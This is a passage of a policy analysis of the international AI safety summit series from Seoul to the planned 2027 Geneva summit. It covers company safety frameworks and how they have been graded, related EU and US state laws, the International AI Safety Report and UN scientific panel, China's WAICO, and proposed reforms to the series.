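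Shared thresholds could have fixed the main weakness in the company commitments. If governments had agreed where severe risk begins, outsiders could have compared each company's figure with a common standard, and the Canadian company's rival would have found it harder to defend 40 points. The commitments say that company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, but the ministers set no figures or method of measurement in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". This is accurate, but a reader who misses the word "develop" could think the countries had already agreed on the thresholds.

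### Preparedness gaps and a wider agenda

It is unclear how far participants discussed preparedness gaps. The phrase appears in none of the Seoul texts, and the UK government mentioned no session or report on the subject in its press releases. Ministers did acknowledge that they needed credible outside evaluations, common guidelines for testing and more evidence about some risks. These are preparedness gaps, but the ministers did not assess how large they were or which to close first. The scientific report could not easily provide this assessment, because the UK government had defined its task in February as reviewing research on the capabilities and risks of AI, not judging whether countries were ready.

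Garfinkel and colleagues had wanted the series to define its aims more sharply, but Seoul broadened them. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, told the summit that it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". In the Declaration, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and also covered digital divides, cultural diversity and environmental sustainability. In *The AI Safety Summit process*, written for the One World Trust, Whitfield called the summit a "muted follow-up" and saw a shift away from safety. CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that the extra topics had diluted what made the first summit unique, but judged that Seoul had kept up the momentum overall.

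There is a reasonable case for the wider agenda. Most of the 27 countries have no frontier AI company, and a meeting only about the risks of other countries' models gives them little reason to send a senior minister. Adding inclusivity to the agenda also addressed some criticisms of Bletchley. The theory of self-reinforcing ambition does not settle the matter, since a broader agenda may attract more effort but make the forum's purpose less clear. Safety still has the most paragraphs in Seoul's Ministerial Statement, with six against four for innovation and three for inclusivity, and the safety paragraphs contain the most specific plans.

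### China's absence from the government texts

China signed neither the Declaration nor the Ministerial Statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an academic account of British AI policy, says that China "refrained from signing" the Declaration. That may overstate how much choice China had, because CSIS reports that the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting, while the Declaration came from the leaders' session. China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is more telling, because Chinese officials attended in person and took part in the discussions on safety. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that China was not part of the agreement. The UK government did not explain why, and said only that it looked forward to "continued engagement".

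This was a step back from Bletchley, where China had signed the main text, and it left a leading AI power outside the plan to define severe-risk thresholds. Zhipu AI did join the company commitments, and two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai, signed in February 2025 (MLex (2025)). These firms made the same published promises as their American rivals, but their signatures did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

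### Evidence of GovAI's influence

None of the Seoul texts mentions GovAI. The direct evidence comes mostly from GovAI itself and shows that it had access to the people involved. GovAI says in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that it attended the Seoul summit, supported the International AI Safety Report and had staff on secondment to the UK's science and technology department and the UK's AI institute. According to its previous annual report, the interim scientific report cites *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues (GovAI). The citation is a documented but modest contribution.

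The UK government's press release quotes Garfinkel, which suggests that officials told him about the company commitments before announcing them. However, it also quotes more than twenty other people from companies, universities and non-profits. GovAI does not claim in either annual report that any of its posts changed an official text, and in the documents from the two summits, no official credits the posts.

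The proposals and the results match most closely on company thresholds, but the companies' commitments have another likely origin. Garfinkel and colleagues had pointed to Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing policies as models, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* traces the commitments to those two policies and a similar one from Google DeepMind.

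## What happened to these aims after Seoul

In January 2025, three weeks before the third summit opened in Paris, GovAI published another blog post, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, including Garfinkel, Anderljung and Trager, wrote that to succeed, the summit should secure the future of the series, keep senior US and Chinese officials involved, and show progress on the promises from Bletchley and Seoul.

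They thought locking in those promises might matter more than strengthening them. Donald Trump was returning to the White House, and it was unclear how his administration would treat AI safety or international talks. Participants might drop out if the summit demanded too much too quickly, whereas later summits could ask for more once the politics allowed it. The credibility of the series was also at stake, since new pledges mean little if nobody has acted on the old ones. This position is more cautious than that of the 2024 post, which called for each summit to be more ambitious than the last. The two are compatible, though, because seeing a promise broken leads other participants to make less effort.

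Dennis and colleagues picked out three promises for follow-up: the companies' safety frameworks, the scientific report and the network of government institutes. They did not mention the ministers' plan to develop shared thresholds for severe risk.

### The companies' frameworks

GovAI helped follow up on the Seoul commitments by hosting a conference with the UK institute in November 2024, where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks. After the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that most of the 16 signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the pledge.

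METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed 12 frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by December 2025. Ten came from original signatories and two from Magic and NVIDIA, which signed later. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories had not published a framework. Dennis and colleagues had hoped that Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would sign too, but none of them is on the list.

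A company can also publish a framework that leaves out part of what it promised. Of the 12 frameworks covered in the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development. Only six include both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The gap in the other six is serious because the strongest promise in the Seoul text was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control.

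The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scores from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with wording such as "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider". Other researchers on the team then checked the scores for consistency.

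Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33% and G42 third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The scores are low partly because the benchmark draws on practices that other industries developed over decades, while AI companies have had only a few years. It may be fairer to compare the companies with one another. A company that adopted the best practice found among them on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

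Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, so the hypothetical Canadian company's 20-point threshold would be unusually precise. Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, because each company could use the others to justify its own risk.

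The study's main limitation is that it grades documents, not conduct. A careful company that writes little down would score badly, and a company could score well on promises it later breaks. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. xAI's draft framework, for example, set specific capability thresholds, but in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final framework, published the next month, no longer contained the thresholds. The scores are also somewhat out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded.

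### Laws that refer to the frameworks

Voluntary frameworks now have some legal force. The EU's AI Act imposes binding safety duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. METR's extracts from the code show that companies must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

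California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Developers that break their own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties that begin in New York on 1 January 2027, including a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further on verification, with a law that will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

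These laws fix two weaknesses of the Seoul commitments, which had no penalties and no one to check compliance. They do less to limit companies' freedom to choose their own thresholds. A Californian developer can still promise little, which leaves little to enforce, and the EU code lets each company define its own levels of risk. In 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

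### Two scientific assessments

Bengio's group published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and a second edition shortly before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. This is close to the annual schedule Garfinkel and colleagues had suggested. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), an account of the New Delhi summit from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the second edition as notably concrete about tools for testing and mitigation and about how ready institutions are. The second edition therefore covers part of what the 2024 post proposed covering in a separate report on preparedness gaps.

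The United Nations now has its own assessment. The General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and confirmed its 40 members in February 2026. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) compares the panel's intended role to that of the IPCC. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

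The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it exists it may be too late. The report found that dozens of governance instruments were already in use but that few measured their real-world effects, which is another of the preparedness gaps the 2024 post referred to.

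The panel has a much wider brief than the International AI Safety Report, covering AI's benefits, the economy, human rights and culture as well as safety. Its members come from every region of the world. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that experts at a Brookings meeting saw views on risk converging across international forums, partly because the two reports identify many of the same problems. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

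Governments thus created something like an "IPCC for AI" through the UN rather than the summits, and without the working group that Garfinkel and colleagues had proposed for studying the question.

### The new institutions and what they do

Together, the new bodies perform some of the functions that Garfinkel and Heim listed for international institutions in July 2023. The two scientific reports develop expert consensus. The network of government institutes does some of the research and evaluation, and its work on common testing methods may also contribute to standards. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. The new name omits the word "safety", as does that of the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and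 Innovation. China was not among the network's ten founding members.

Access to unreleased models still depends on national arrangements. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, but rules out mandatory licensing. These arrangements are firmer than the loosely worded testing agreement at Bletchley, though companies can still decline to take part. No international body audits the companies, and the UN panel calls the institutions that could provide independent assessments "embryonic".

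The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes closest to meeting another aim on the 2023 list, helping states to reach agreements, though so far it has produced more discussion than agreement. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Some of the experts whom Tanner and colleagues heard said the session gave many governments from poorer countries their first real chance to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. In the written consultations beforehand, governments ranked building up their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

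China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than anything the summits have produced. WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023.

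On paper, WAICO could help states reach agreements and perhaps develop standards, but it is too new to have done either. Speakers at the Brookings meeting noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. Xinhua is Chinese state media and the Brookings meeting was mostly Western, so neither is a neutral source.

WAICO also weakens one argument for the summits. Dennis and colleagues had written that the series was the only international AI forum, apart from the UN, in which China considered itself a founding member. Garfinkel and Heim had argued in 2023 that China would be more willing to adopt a framework it had helped create, and China now has one that it largely created itself. The summits still have a role, because the United States is not in WAICO.

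### The United States and China at the summits

The Paris and New Delhi summits were much larger than the first two and spent less of their time on safety. France invited about 90 countries and organised the work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust track. Dennis and colleagues thought this broader approach might bring in emerging AI powers such as India, but might also dilute the summits' original purpose. India opened its summit to 300,000 people, and the Brookings account calls it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

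Attendance at the Paris summit turned out to be a poor measure of support for the aims of the series. The US vice-president, JD Vance, spoke there, so the summit literally met the test of senior American engagement. But he criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech, and the United States did not sign the summit's statement, although China did.

A year later in New Delhi, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the rest of the G7, in signing the Delhi Declaration. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the same summit that the US "totally" rejected "global governance of AI". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Declaration concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI and refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, so signing it committed the US to very little.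 Brookings interprets the signature as a sign that Washington may accept soft cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. That seems plausible, and it fits with the US sending only a White House adviser to the UN Dialogue in July.

In 2026 China and the United States endorsed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley. Getting both to agree meant including much less about severe risks. The summit therefore met the narrower aim of keeping the two countries in one forum, but did little to advance the 2023 aim of bringing China into a framework on frontier safety.

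### Reforms to the series and the plans for Geneva

Dennis and colleagues called the future of the summit series perhaps the most crucial goal for Paris. They wanted a clear focus, preferably on the trust and safety of advanced AI, a regular schedule, and hosts chosen two summits ahead. They suggested that a country with frontier AI companies could co-host each summit with a country that has none. Velasco and colleagues, including Garfinkel, gave a more detailed design in their memo of the same month, though not every author endorsed every recommendation.

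The memo's main proposal is to split the summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group would negotiate the governance of advanced AI, with the leading AI companies probably attending as observers. The provisional list for this group has 15 countries, including China, India and the United States, plus the EU. The second track would be open to many more countries and cover AI in the public interest. The host could pursue its own priorities there without crowding out the first track.

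A small permanent team would support both tracks and keep records of past promises, and each host would add its own staff. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate the agenda over several years, and officials would hold technical meetings between the annual summits. Velasco and colleagues did not propose a full secretariat because they thought the early summits had succeeded partly by letting leaders shape them. Leaders who can't shape a summit have less reason to use their political influence to support it.

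The first track excludes most of the world from the most important talks, which Velasco and colleagues accept in order to keep the group small enough to reach agreement. Only members of the core group could bid to host, but Switzerland, the next host, is not on the provisional list. Yet the memo also recommends neutral venues, and few countries have a stronger claim to neutrality than Switzerland.

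Governments have adopted little of this design. In a July 2026 update, written without Garfinkel, Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings, so that growing public participation would not displace work on frontier AI. The main improvement is that hosts are now known about as far ahead as the two groups of researchers had wanted. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that Switzerland will host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

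The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it two priorities: using AI for prosperity, and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe. This returns safety to the headline aims, but the published plans do not mention frontier AI, the Seoul commitments or a separate track for the leading AI powers. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. The government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs and says sponsors will not influence the official agenda or political results (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)).

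The summits have become less frequent, however. Dennis and colleagues thought the early interval of six to nine months might suit the pace of AI, but acknowledged that busy leaders would struggle to meet that often. The Paris and New Delhi summits were a year apart, and Geneva will follow 16 months after New Delhi. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, leading systems at the time of the Geneva summit would complete tasks roughly 5 to 16 times as long as leading systems could in February 2026, when the New Delhi summit took place.
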